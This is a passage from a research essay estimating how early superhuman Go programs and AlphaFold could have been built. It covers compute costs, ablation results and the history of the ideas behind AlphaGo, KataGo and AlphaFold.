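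The ratings are less certain. hippke avoided lopsided matches by pairing each version with one that had half the nodes, but the errors add up over 12 steps. Games between versions of one program also exaggerate differences in strength, which is why the two lists give 631 and 379 points for the same pair. This probably makes the slowest versions look weaker than they are. But the starting rating comes from games among programs, so 2,850 on that scale may not equal Kasparov's 2,850. Zhukov's main result, that a 2020 program beat a 2005 program while using a tiny fraction of the computing, does not depend on either scale.

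The most serious objection is that programmers relied on modern hardware to develop the software. Kominek noted that the Stockfish team develops the program on what is effectively a supercomputer, then releases it for desktops and phones. De Man agreed that faster hardware had made it possible to test changes in many quick games. Programmers in 1994 could not have tested on that scale on any ordinary budget. A 486 could have run the program, so the ten-year gap is a hardware overhang. But only part of the gap can be deferred progress, because more money in 1994 might not have produced the program.

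### Why neural programs need more from old machines

hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. It reached about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needed about half the computing for the same rating. hippke found that the disadvantage grew on slower machines, especially without a GPU.

Stockfish 8 evaluates a position with a short list of hand-written rules, so even a slow processor can evaluate thousands of positions. A large network has to multiply and add millions of numbers for every position. A slow enough machine has time to evaluate only one position per move, and an even slower one cannot finish a move within the time limit. The network also has to fit in memory. The small one that Stockfish added in 2020 takes about 20 megabytes, more than most 486 computers had.

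Running a network still costs almost nothing next to training it. KataGo's 20-block network has about 24 million weights and uses nearly all of them at each of the board's 361 points, with one multiplication and one addition each time:

$$24 \times 10^6 \times 361 \times 2 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP per position}$$

If KataGo examines 512 positions for each of about 105 moves, a whole game takes roughly $9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. Its training took about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, enough for two million such games. Training takes so much computation because the program has to play millions of games against itself, with a search on every move, and then learn from them. A computer far too slow to train a network may therefore be able to run one comfortably.

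### Which desktop could have played professional Go

Nobody seems to have run a Go test like hippke's on old computers, but several results show how little search a modern network needs. In an early example, a 12-layer network built by Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) beat the traditional program GnuGo in 97% of games without searching.

Modern networks are much stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the strength of a recent KataGo network on the scale of goratings.org, a site that rates professional players. Without search, the network's rating was about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With eight playouts per move, it was about 3,063, which would place it among the world's top 500 players. The network was superhuman with more than 128 playouts, and at 512 its rating was about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human's.

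This network has 40 blocks, so each position takes about $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP. The table gives estimated times per move on three older desktops, assuming they run at a quarter of their peak speed.

| Playouts per move | Strength | 3 GHz Pentium 4 (about 2003) | Quad-core PC (2007) | PC with a graphics card (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (network only) | weak professional | 11 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
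| 8 | top 500 | 1.5 minutes | 14 seconds | 1 second |
| 128 | about the best humans | 24 minutes | 4 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 512 | far above any human | 1.6 hours | 15 minutes | 70 seconds |

A desktop from about 2003 could have run a professional-strength network, and one from 2008 with a good graphics card could have run a superhuman one. The network takes up just under 200 megabytes, which a well-equipped 2003 PC could hold. Getting it to run would have taken some work. According to KataGo's release notes, the faster version for ordinary processors fails completely on older chips, and the slower version runs at about half the speed.

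The professional rating without search may be too high. A commenter on Christiano's post put KataGo, running on one processor core with one playout per move, at 5 dan on the Online Go Server, a strong amateur rank. The commenter added that older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters. Even if a network needs eight playouts per move to reach professional strength, the 2003 machine could run them at a slow tournament pace.

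Smaller networks could move the date earlier. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists one from September 2025 that is between the project's old 6-block and 10-block networks in size but may match its 15-block or weaker 20-block networks in strength. It should need only about a tenth as much computation per position as a 20-block network, so a PC from around 2000 could have examined dozens of positions a minute. But its maker seems to have tuned it to beat very strong opponents, and it may play badly when behind or in unfamiliar positions.

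All of these networks had far more training than anyone could have paid for in 2003. Based on hardware prices, that training was affordable by about 2008, when an ordinary desktop could also have run the trained networks. Strong play therefore didn't require the 176 GPUs that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, which partly made up for networks much weaker than KataGo's.

### How far search can replace training

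A program with a weaker network can compensate by searching more during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. Hex has simple rules and gets harder as the board grows, and an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on Hex boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saving 2,800 versions during training. Each pair of versions then played 1,024 games, and the best versions played MoHex to set the top of the rating scale. Training took about 500 GPU-hours. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, and a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of its games.

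Jones then varied the search on the 9-by-9 board from 1 to 512 nodes a move. Ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search at the same strength. If $T$ is training compute and $S$ is search compute per move, a fixed strength requires roughly

$$S \propto T^{-\log_{10} 15} \approx T^{-1.2}$$

Jones was surprised that the two rates were so close, because he had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

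In absolute terms, search still takes far less compute than training to win a single match. For one of Jones's smaller networks, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives about 4.1 million FLOP per node, so a 512-node search takes about two billion FLOP. Jones's largest 9-by-9 training runs used up to $10^{17}$ FLOP.

If Go followed the same rule, a team in 2008 could have trained a KataGo-like program with a tenth of the computing, for about $40,000 in hardware instead of $380,000, and made up for it by searching 15 times as much during play. The program would have needed about 1,900 playouts a move instead of 128, which would have taken a little over four minutes on one 2008 graphics card or about a minute on four. For a small group hoping to beat one champion, the savings would have been well worth the slower play.

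At Jones's rate, increasing search from 1 node to 512 makes up for only about a 200-fold cut in training, and the benefit of more search levels off for every network. Full-board Go is also much larger than any game Jones tested.

Neumann and Gros found similar regularities in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). If their results carry over to Go, DeepMind could have made AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero stronger with the same training compute by using networks up to 100 times larger. But larger networks take longer to run, which matters when a program has limited time to choose a move. This would have mattered even more in 2008, when a network 100 times the size of KataGo's 20-block one would have needed about seven seconds to evaluate a single position on a graphics card.

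## Which ideas behind superhuman Go were known before 2015

By about 2008 a funder could have bought enough graphics cards to train AlphaGo. Writing the program would also have required knowing its methods, most of which had precursors by then. But the early neural networks played Go badly, and until 2014 nobody had found out how much making them larger improved their play.

### How the parts work together

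AlphaGo's policy network takes the board as input in the form of a stack of 19-by-19 grids and gives every move a probability. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors, called filters, at every point of the board. Each layer detects patterns in the previous layer's output, so later layers can detect larger and more complicated shapes. The value network has almost the same structure but outputs a single number, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

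MCTS uses both networks. It starts at the current position and works its way down the tree it has built so far. At each position $s$ it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of earlier visits to the move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, and $N$ is its number of visits. The sum is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant $c$, which was 5 in the first AlphaGo, controls how widely the search explores.

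Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. A move that the policy network rates at 30%, already tried 49 times, gets a bonus of $5 \times 0.30 \times 10/50 = 0.30$. An untried move rated at 1% gets $5 \times 0.01 \times 10/1 = 0.50$. An untried move's average result counts as zero, so the search will try the 1% move unless the 30% move's average is above 0.20. One visit halves the 1% move's bonus to 0.25, and if the result is bad, the search returns to the 30% move. An untried move rated at 0.01% gets a bonus of only 0.005, so AlphaGo will usually never try it.

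When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick trial game. It includes that score in the average for every move on the path, then starts again from the top of the tree. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most.

AlphaGo Zero has one network that supplies both the probabilities and the position estimate, and it plays no trial games. It also uses the search for training. The program plays against itself, searching 1,600 times before each move, and the search usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

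$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term compares the network's estimate $v$ with the actual result $z$. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities $p$ match $\pi$, the share of visits that the search gave each move. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

### The first version of each part

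Silver and colleagues credit earlier work for nearly every part of their Go program, and so does *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017).

| Part | Early versions | Version in AlphaGo or AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1980; in Go from 1994 | 2014 |
| Judging positions by learning from self-play | checkers, 1960s; backgammon and Go, 1994 | 2015 |
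| Search with trial games | 1993 | MCTS, 2006 |
| Predicting expert moves with a convolutional network | 2008 | 2014 |
| Steering MCTS with predicted moves | 2007 | rule above, based on one from 2011 |
| Using a learned position estimate in MCTS | 2007 | 2015 |
| Batch normalisation | – | 2015 |
| Residual network | – | 2015 |
| Training on the search's own choices | 2003 | 2017 |

Self-play is one of the oldest of these ideas. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, had reached master level by 1994 with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. It used temporal-difference learning, which nudges the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one. In 1994 Nicol Schraudolph, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski tried this approach in Go with a small convolutional network, which beat a very simple program called Wally.

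Markus Enzenberger's NeuroGo followed in 1996. With search added, it matched the traditional program GnuGo on a 9-by-9 board. On the full board it reached only about 13 kyu, the level of a casual player. The same method had reached master level in backgammon, but it came nowhere near that in Go, at least with networks of that size.

The two newest parts, batch normalisation and residual networks, came from image recognition. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training to keep them in a workable range. Residual networks have shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, which makes it possible to train much deeper networks.

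AlphaGo Zero's training loop has partial precursors. In 2003 Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr trained a program to imitate whichever actions had done best in simple trial runs. In 2014 Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues trained networks on the output of MCTS in Atari video games, but never used those networks in the search. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol used part of the loop. Its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo had played with search, and DeepMind repeated this process several times.

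### How much strength each part added

Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo and rated the reduced versions on a single machine with eight GPUs. Two opponents are included for comparison.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Fan Hui | 2908 |
| AlphaGo, complete | 2890 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 2416 |
| AlphaGo without trial games | 2177 |
| AlphaGo without the policy network | 2077 |
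| Crazy Stone | 1929 |
| AlphaGo's policy network with no search | 1517 |

The version without the value network is the closest to what people knew how to build at the end of 2014. It was about two dans stronger than Crazy Stone, a large improvement for one year, but by the Elo formula it would have won only about 6% of its games against Fan Hui. Running the complete program on a cluster added 250 Elo points, and the same gain here would raise that to about 20%. Facebook's program Darkforest, which also combined a deep policy network with MCTS and had no value network, was about as strong as Zen and Crazy Stone in early 2016. A team with 2014's ideas would therefore have had the best Go program in the world, but it would still have lost to professionals.

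A value network may not be strictly necessary. AlphaGo Zero's network later reached an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, above Fan Hui's rating, but it was trained to imitate a search that relied on position estimates.

Self-play contributed to AlphaGo indirectly. After self-play training, the policy network won more than 80% of its games against the earlier version, which had learned only from human games. The search still worked better with the earlier version, and Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human players consider a wider variety of good moves. AlphaGo used the improved network mainly to generate games for training the value network.

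The 2015 ideas are easier to judge because the AlphaGo described in the 2016 paper used neither. Its networks were plain stacks of convolutional layers. The version that beat Lee had the same basic design, with wider layers, more training and the repeated rounds of value training. It rated 3,739 on the scale used by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, about 600 points above the version that beat Fan Hui five months earlier. Faster chips account for some of that gain. A program that started from human games therefore did not need residual networks to beat one of the best players in the world.

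It is less certain that a program could have taught itself Go without residual layers. DeepMind compared four network designs for AlphaGo Zero, training each on the same two million self-play games. The designs varied in whether they used residual layers and whether they combined the policy and value networks. Residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about another 600.

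The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Subtracting 600 points for the residual layers leaves about 4,600, and subtracting another 600 for the combined network leaves about 4,000. Both figures are above the rating of the version that beat Lee. These estimates are rough because the tests used the smaller network from the three-day run. Some of the gain from the residual networks also came from depth, since they had 39 layers in their main part and the plain networks had 12. None of the tests isolates the effect of batch normalisation.

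A bigger problem is that all four networks learned from games that the finished AlphaGo Zero had played. An older design learning from its own weaker games could have fallen further behind or stopped improving. I think it would still have surpassed professionals eventually, but the ablations don't prove it.

### The game records

AlphaGo's policy network learned from 160,000 KGS games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, but half as many would probably have been enough. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) used the same number of KGS games a year earlier. One network predicted 55% of the expert moves in the positions it was trained on and 54.5% in new ones. A network with too little data does much better on positions it has already seen, so this one had more data than it could use.

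KGS opened around 2000. If games between strong players accumulated at a steady rate until 2014, the archive reached half its 2014 size in about 2007. This rough estimate suggests that the game records became available at about the same time as the hardware.

The same games were much less useful for judging positions. Each game has hundreds of positions but only one winner, so 160,000 games give 160,000 results. When Silver and colleagues trained a value network on them, it memorised the results of particular games, and its error on new games was about twice its error on the training games. They fixed this by having the policy network play 30 million games against itself and taking a single position from each.

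Generating the games took about $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, at roughly 250 moves a game and $2.8 \times 10^9$ FLOP a move. That is a tenth of the estimate for the rest of AlphaGo's training. The games didn't need to be very good either. Wu points out that the policy network chose its moves without any search, and the games still trained a decent value network.

A program could have learned to judge positions from human games. In 2017 DeepMind trained a single network to predict both moves and results from the KGS games, weighting the results much less than the moves, and halved the earlier error in predicting the results of new games. Nobody seems to have tried this early enough to speed up progress in Go.

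AlphaGo Zero made records of human games unnecessary. Its network predicted human moves less accurately than a network with the same architecture trained on those games, but it played better within 24 hours of training.

### Why the networks of 2008 stayed small

*Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sutskever and Nair, 2008) described the main idea of AlphaGo's policy network, training a convolutional network to predict expert moves, seven years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. The typical network in the paper had fifteen filters in its first layer and one in its second, for a total of a few thousand weights. It predicted about 34% of expert moves, and several networks combined reached 37%. Maddison's largest network had 2.3 million weights and predicted 55%.

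Maddison and colleagues also trained smaller networks, which show what the 2008 design was missing:

| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

The smallest network did about as well as the 2008 networks. Making it eight times wider, without adding layers, took it from almost always losing to GnuGo to usually winning.

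That wider network has roughly half a million weights. Training it for ten passes over 27 million positions takes about $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. That would have taken two weeks on one 2008 graphics card running at a quarter of its peak speed, or perhaps ten weeks with poorly optimised code. An ordinary processor would have needed many months. Sutskever and Nair could not have seen the benefit on the networks they trained, but they could have seen it by training the wider network on a graphics card that a student could buy.

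The training methods were also mostly old. MIT FutureTech dates the general use of backpropagation, the standard way to train multilayer networks, to the mid-1980s. Maddison and colleagues used a basic version of it with random starting weights. Their networks did use rectifiers, which set negative signals to zero and became popular only after 2008. But Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, found rectifiers only slightly better than the older tanh function. They also found that adding layers or filters nearly always improved accuracy, and that running time was their main limit. Their final network took four days to train. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, training it on equally expensive hardware from 2008 would have taken about three weeks.

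Better inputs don't explain the difference either. Information about recent moves raised the accuracy of AlphaGo's policy network by about seven percentage points, but Sutskever and Nair's network already received the previous moves as input.

Go programmers had sensible reasons not to try a bigger network in 2008. Rémi Coulom's 2007 pattern-matching method predicted 35% of expert moves without a neural network. Programs that only predicted moves also played badly. Erik van der Werf and colleagues concluded in 2003 that move prediction was not enough for strong play, after GnuGo consistently beat their network. MCTS programs also depended on playing many trial games quickly. AlphaGo's policy network later took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, while the simple policy for its trial games took 2 microseconds. In 2008, making the move predictor 1,500 times slower would have seemed likely to weaken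 a program.

The large convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest changed people's minds. Ilya Sutskever helped build that network and also co-wrote the 2008 and 2014 Go papers and the AlphaGo paper. He had the idea of using convolutional networks for Go early, and came back to it with much larger networks after they had worked on images. Clark and Storkey published similar results within weeks of Maddison and colleagues, and neither group knew of the other's work, as one would expect if both were responding to the ImageNet result.

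### Gains that appear only at scale

Work on language models suggests that a good idea can show little benefit when tested with little computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computing various improvements save. Most of those tested saved the same proportion at any scale, and together these saved less than tenfold. The saving from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of language network, with transformers, the kind behind today's chatbots, grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to about $10^{22}$ FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a saving of several hundredfold.

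Gundlach and colleagues conclude that researchers with little computing power may overlook an important idea because it looks minor at their scale. Their networks had at most 29 million weights, so the largest savings are extrapolated. They also warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

Similarly, in Go, a convolutional network with 16 filters predicted moves about as well as Aya, a conventional program that predicted 38.8% correctly, while one with 128 filters did far better. Networks of the size used in 2008 therefore showed no clear advantage over hand-made patterns. But the advantage appeared at a size that one graphics card could handle, so the 2008 researchers were much closer to finding it than the language-model results alone would suggest.

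A minor idea can also look important when it is tested only on small networks. Clark and Storkey got a considerable improvement from forcing their networks to treat mirror-image positions alike. Maddison and colleagues found that a similar restriction raised the accuracy of a three-layer network by one percentage point but did not improve a six-layer network. Researchers who could train only small networks had good reason to work on tricks like this.

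*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were already increasing their computing power. If so, researchers with less computing power might have found methods that worked well with less. KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in computation is some evidence that such methods existed for Go, although Wu found them by improving a system that already worked.

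### When the whole recipe could have come together

AlphaGo could not have beaten professionals without its value network, and nobody before DeepMind had trained a deep value network for Go. If that strictly counts as a new idea, then missing ideas limited progress until 2015, the year AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, and there was almost no delay once the ideas were complete.

That reading seems too strict, because Go programmers had been training networks to judge positions since 1994, and MCTS had used learned estimates since 2007. They lacked a policy network good enough to generate useful games. DeepMind had one by the time of the paper by Maddison and colleagues, and its program beat Fan Hui about ten months later. The fix for memorised game results was clever, but a team that had got that far would probably have found it or something like it.

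The date of the deep policy network therefore matters most. By 2008, MCTS, usable graphics cards and probably enough game records existed. A team starting then would have needed perhaps a year or two to write the software and discover that larger networks played much better, and another year or two to add a value network and make the program strong enough to beat a top professional. The earliest plausible date for the complete method is therefore about 2010.

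Being that early would have taken some luck, since the team would have had to commit to large networks before there was much evidence for them. After ImageNet in 2012, that commitment was much easier to justify, and a well-funded group that made it immediately could have had the method by 2013 or 2014. For a program that starts from human games, a reasonable central estimate is 2012, give or take about two years. A program that taught itself from scratch would probably have come later, because it needed far more computing and a training loop that nobody had completed before 2017.

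## Which ideas behind AlphaFold were known before 2018

Early versions of nearly every idea in AlphaGo existed by 2008. AlphaFold 2 built on protein research from the 1990s, but it also used several machine-learning ideas that were less than three years old when DeepMind submitted its predictions in 2020. AlphaFold 1 relied on older ideas, so sustained funding could more easily have produced it earlier.

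### Why simple correlations failed

In the early 1990s researchers began to look for contacts in proteins by searching alignments for pairs of positions that mutate together. A common measure was the mutual information between positions $i$ and $j$:

$$MI_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_{ij}(a,b)\,\ln\frac{f_{ij}(a,b)}{f_i(a)\,f_j(b)}$$

Here $f_i(a)$ is the share of sequences with amino acid $a$ at position $i$, and $f_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share with $a$ at $i$ and $b$ at $j$. If the two positions vary independently, the score is zero. If each position has one of two amino acids equally often, and the two positions always change together, the score is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Researchers predicted that the highest-scoring pairs touch.

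CASP added a category for contact prediction in 1996, but according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), the predictions stayed unreliable until 2016.

The same approach worked fairly well for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. Lapedes, Giraud and Jarzynski (2012), in *Using Sequence Alignments to Predict Protein Structure and Stability With High Accuracy*, explained why it worked less well for proteins. A base in RNA usually pairs with only one other base, so it makes sense to examine each pair separately. But an amino acid in a protein touches several others, which touch several more, and correlations spread through the whole network.

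Suppose position A touches B, and B touches C, but A and C are far apart. For simplicity, each position is described here by one number that varies between related proteins, such as the size of its amino acid. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C will have a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ without touching. If two other positions, D and E, touch but have a correlation of only 0.5, ranking pairs by correlation puts the false contact A–C above the true contact D–E.

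The partial correlation removes the part of the A–C correlation that comes from B:

$$r_{AC \cdot B} = \frac{r_{AC} - r_{AB}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{0.36} = 0$$

The same calculation for A and B, removing the effect of C, gives 0.62. The true contact survives and the false one disappears.

In *Disentangling Direct from Indirect Co-Evolution of Residues in Protein Alignments*, Burger and van Nimwegen (2010) found that chains of co-evolving contacts commonly run right through a protein and explain a large fraction of the correlations between distant positions.

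### Models of the whole protein

With more than three positions, the correction has to account for all the others at once. Stein, Marks and Sander (2015), in *Inferring Pairwise Interactions from Biological Data Using Maximum-Entropy Probability Models*, show that for ordinary numbers this only requires inverting the table of covariances between all the positions. Amino acids are categories rather than numbers, so the full method fits a probability model to entire sequences:

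$$P(x_1,\dots,x_L) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} e_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\Big)$$

The $h$ terms describe which amino acids each position favours, and the $e$ terms the direct couplings between pairs of positions. Researchers adjust both until the model reproduces the frequencies of single amino acids and of pairs in the alignment. Many models could do that, so researchers choose the one with maximum entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond those frequencies. Pairs of positions with strong couplings are the predicted contacts.

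The difficulty is computing $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For a protein of 100 amino acids, it is a sum over $20^{100}$, or about $10^{130}$, possible sequences. By 2011 researchers had a good shortcut, inverting a covariance table as in the simpler case. For this protein the table has 2,000 rows, and an ordinary PC from 2000 could have inverted it in about a minute. But estimating the roughly two million couplings also takes many related sequences, and in 2000 most protein families had few.

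Lapedes and colleagues described the method in a paper they wrote in 2002, before the method became successful, but they did not post the paper in a widely read archive until 2012. They tested a model of this kind on 11 protein families with more than 200 sequences each. On average, it predicted contacts more accurately than the method they believed was the best published at the time. They identified the number of sequences per family as one of the model's main limits.

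Martin Weigt and colleagues published a similar approach in 2009. They predicted six contacts between two kinds of bacterial protein that bind to each other. According to *Correlated mutations via regularized multinomial regression*, all six pairs were close together in the crystal structure. Debora Marks and colleagues folded whole proteins from predicted contacts in *3D Protein Structure Predicted from Sequence* (2011), which cites two related papers by Lapedes and Giraud from 1999.

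The main mathematical idea went largely unused for seven to ten years. Developing it would have required a few salaries and almost no computing, so this looks like the clearest case of delayed progress in AlphaFold's history. I wouldn't count the full seven years as avoidable delay, because the shortage of sequences would have limited the results in 2002 even with more funding.

### From contacts to distances

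The next advance was to use convolutional networks, which came from image recognition. A table of couplings between every pair of positions resembles an image, as does a map of which pairs touch, and a convolutional network can learn the patterns that contacts form. For example, two strands lying side by side produce a diagonal line of contacts, so a strong coupling with no others nearby is suspect, and a gap in a line is probably a missed contact.

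In 2016, Jinbo Xu's group used a deep residual network, a design then only a year old, to predict contacts, the pairs of amino acids that lie close together in a folded protein. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the best contact predictions had a precision of over 45% in the 2016 CASP competition and 70% in the 2018 one. The Academy attributes most of the increase between the two to deep learning.

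These networks predicted only whether each pair of amino acids was close together, usually within 8 ångströms. In 2018 Xu's group and DeepMind, apparently independently, changed the output to probabilities for different distances. Xu kept only the most likely distance for each pair and passed it to a standard folding program, while AlphaFold 1 used all the probabilities. If a network gives a 40% chance of 8 ångströms and a 35% chance of 14, Xu's method uses only the 8, but AlphaFold 1 considers both and can use the distances between other pairs to determine which one fits.

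AlphaFold 1 did this by turning the probabilities into a score for any proposed shape, roughly

$$V = -\sum_{i<j}\Big[\ln p_{ij}(d_{ij}) - \ln p_{\text{ref}}(d_{ij})\Big]$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two amino acids in the proposed shape, $p_{ij}$ is the probability the network gives that distance, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is how common the distance is in general. Without the second term, the score would favour distances just because they are common. After smoothing, $V$ works like an energy, and gradient descent changes the shape in small steps that lower it.

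According to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, DeepMind first used more complicated methods, including one that assembled the protein from fragments, and discovered halfway through the 2018 contest that gradient descent alone was good enough. Researchers were so used to feeding contacts into elaborate folding software that hardly anyone, including at DeepMind, had thought the software might be unnecessary.

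### Whether Xu and Zhang could have matched AlphaFold 1

AlQuraishi plausibly claims that Xu's and Yang Zhang's groups together knew enough to rival AlphaFold 1. Zhang's group came second in the 2018 contest while still predicting only whether pairs of amino acids were in contact, thanks to I-TASSER, folding software that also uses known structures. AlQuraishi guessed that without DeepMind the field might have combined Zhang's approach with Xu's by the 2020 contest, which would mean AlphaFold 1 came about two years early.

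Nobody built the combination in time to test it, and AlQuraishi called his own account of what the field would have done "highly speculative". He attributed about half of AlphaFold 1's gain to its ideas and half to the engineering of its neural network. If he is right, the two groups would have needed better engineers as well as each other's methods.

In Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), John Jumper described AlphaFold 1's network as an off-the-shelf design from computer vision. This makes the engineering look a little less important, because an academic group could have used the same design, although training it well might still have been hard.

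### What AlphaFold 2 added

AlphaFold 1 reduced the alignment to correlations between pairs of positions before its network did most of its processing. AlphaFold 2 keeps the aligned sequences and processes them with attention. In an attention layer, the network calculates for each item how much information to take from every other item, however far apart they are. AlphaFold 2 applies attention along the rows of the alignment to relate positions within one protein, and along the columns to relate the same position across related proteins.

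Alongside the alignment, AlphaFold 2 keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions. Each of the network's 48 main blocks updates the table from the alignment by multiplying features of two positions and summing the results over all the sequences. This resembles the old covariance calculation, except that the network learns which features to multiply and repeats the calculation in every block. The table then influences how the next block processes the alignment.

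Another set of updates helps make the pairs consistent. If $i$ is 5 ångströms from $j$, and $j$ is 6 from $k$, then $i$ and $k$ can be at most 11 apart. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to. Jumper and colleagues tried two kinds of triangle update, and either alone produced accurate structures.

The last part of the network, the structure module, places the atoms. AlphaFold 1 folded the chain by turning its joints, and Jumper compares a typical protein of 300 amino acids to a robot arm with 900 joints, where turning one joint can swing everything beyond it. AlphaFold 2 cuts the chain into separate pieces, one per amino acid, starts them all at the same point, and moves them into place in eight steps. The module uses invariant point attention, which compares positions in space regardless of how the whole protein is turned. The error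 measure aligns the predicted and true structures on each amino acid in turn and measures how far all the other atoms are from their true positions.

AlphaFold 2 is trained end to end, so errors in the final coordinates are used to adjust every earlier part of the network. AlphaFold 1's network was trained to predict distances, and the folded structure wasn't used to train it. AlphaFold 2 also feeds its output back through the network several times, which the team called recycling.

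Two further training methods get more out of the available data. In the first, the training program hides some of the amino acids in the alignment and the network predicts them, so it learns about co-evolution without anyone choosing a formula for it. In the second, called self-distillation, a trained network predicts structures for about 350,000 sequences, and a new network learns from a mixture of 75% predicted and 25% experimental structures.

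Most of these ideas had recent sources outside protein research:

| Ingredient | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding outputs back in | computer vision | by 2016 |
| Attention-based networks | machine translation | 2017 |
| End-to-end prediction of protein structure | AlQuraishi; John Ingraham and colleagues | 2018 |
| Networks that handle rotation in 3D | machine learning on geometric data | 2018 |
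| Filling in hidden parts of the input | the language model BERT | 2018 |
| Attention along rows and columns | computer vision | 2018–2019 |
| Self-distillation with added noise | image recognition | 2019 |

According to Jumper's Nobel lecture, DeepMind had its own version of the structure module by around October 2018, before CASP announced that year's results. Using AlphaFold 1's distance predictions as input, it scored about 2 GDT points below AlphaFold 1, but the result convinced the team that end-to-end prediction would work. The team then started again on the evolutionary data, with hidden amino acids and attention along rows and columns, and almost immediately did better than its earlier work.

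### What the ablations found

Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that AlphaFold 2 scores about 30 GDT points more than AlphaFold 1, and gave approximate figures for what removing some of its parts costs:

| Change to AlphaFold 2 | Loss in GDT points |
|---|---|
| Pairwise correlations instead of the full alignment | 1–2 |
| No invariant point attention | 2–2.5 |
| No invariant point attention and no recycling | 12–15 |

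Removing a single part almost always had a small effect. The last row shows the most damaging experiment the team ran, and even that version kept about half of the lead over AlphaFold 1. Removing two parts together did far more damage than their small individual effects would suggest. Jumper's explanation is that the team had solved many problems in two different ways, so the network could lose either solution but not both. *Starting at Go*, a 2023 commentary, describes the contributions of the parts as largely adding up to the whole, which doesn't fit Jumper's figures.

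In these results, using the full alignment was worth one or two points, although AlQuraishi had guessed in 2020, before DeepMind published the details, that it was the most important change. The pairwise statistics that researchers had by 2011 would therefore have been nearly good enough as input, given the rest of the design and enough sequences. AlphaFold 2's handling of rotation, to which many commentators credited its success, was worth little more than the full alignment.

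It is harder to judge how much AlphaFold 2 needed attention. In *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a 2025 talk, Jumper said that replacing the older convolutional networks with a standard transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, gives about the same accuracy. The large gains came from adapting the transformer to proteins. But during development the team once deleted the convolutional layers from a mixed design without replacing them, and accuracy improved. A version of AlphaFold 2 built with the methods of 2016 might have worked, but none of the published ablations removes attention altogether, so nobody can say how well.

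Self-distillation was helpful but not essential, since the network reaches high accuracy on experimental structures alone.

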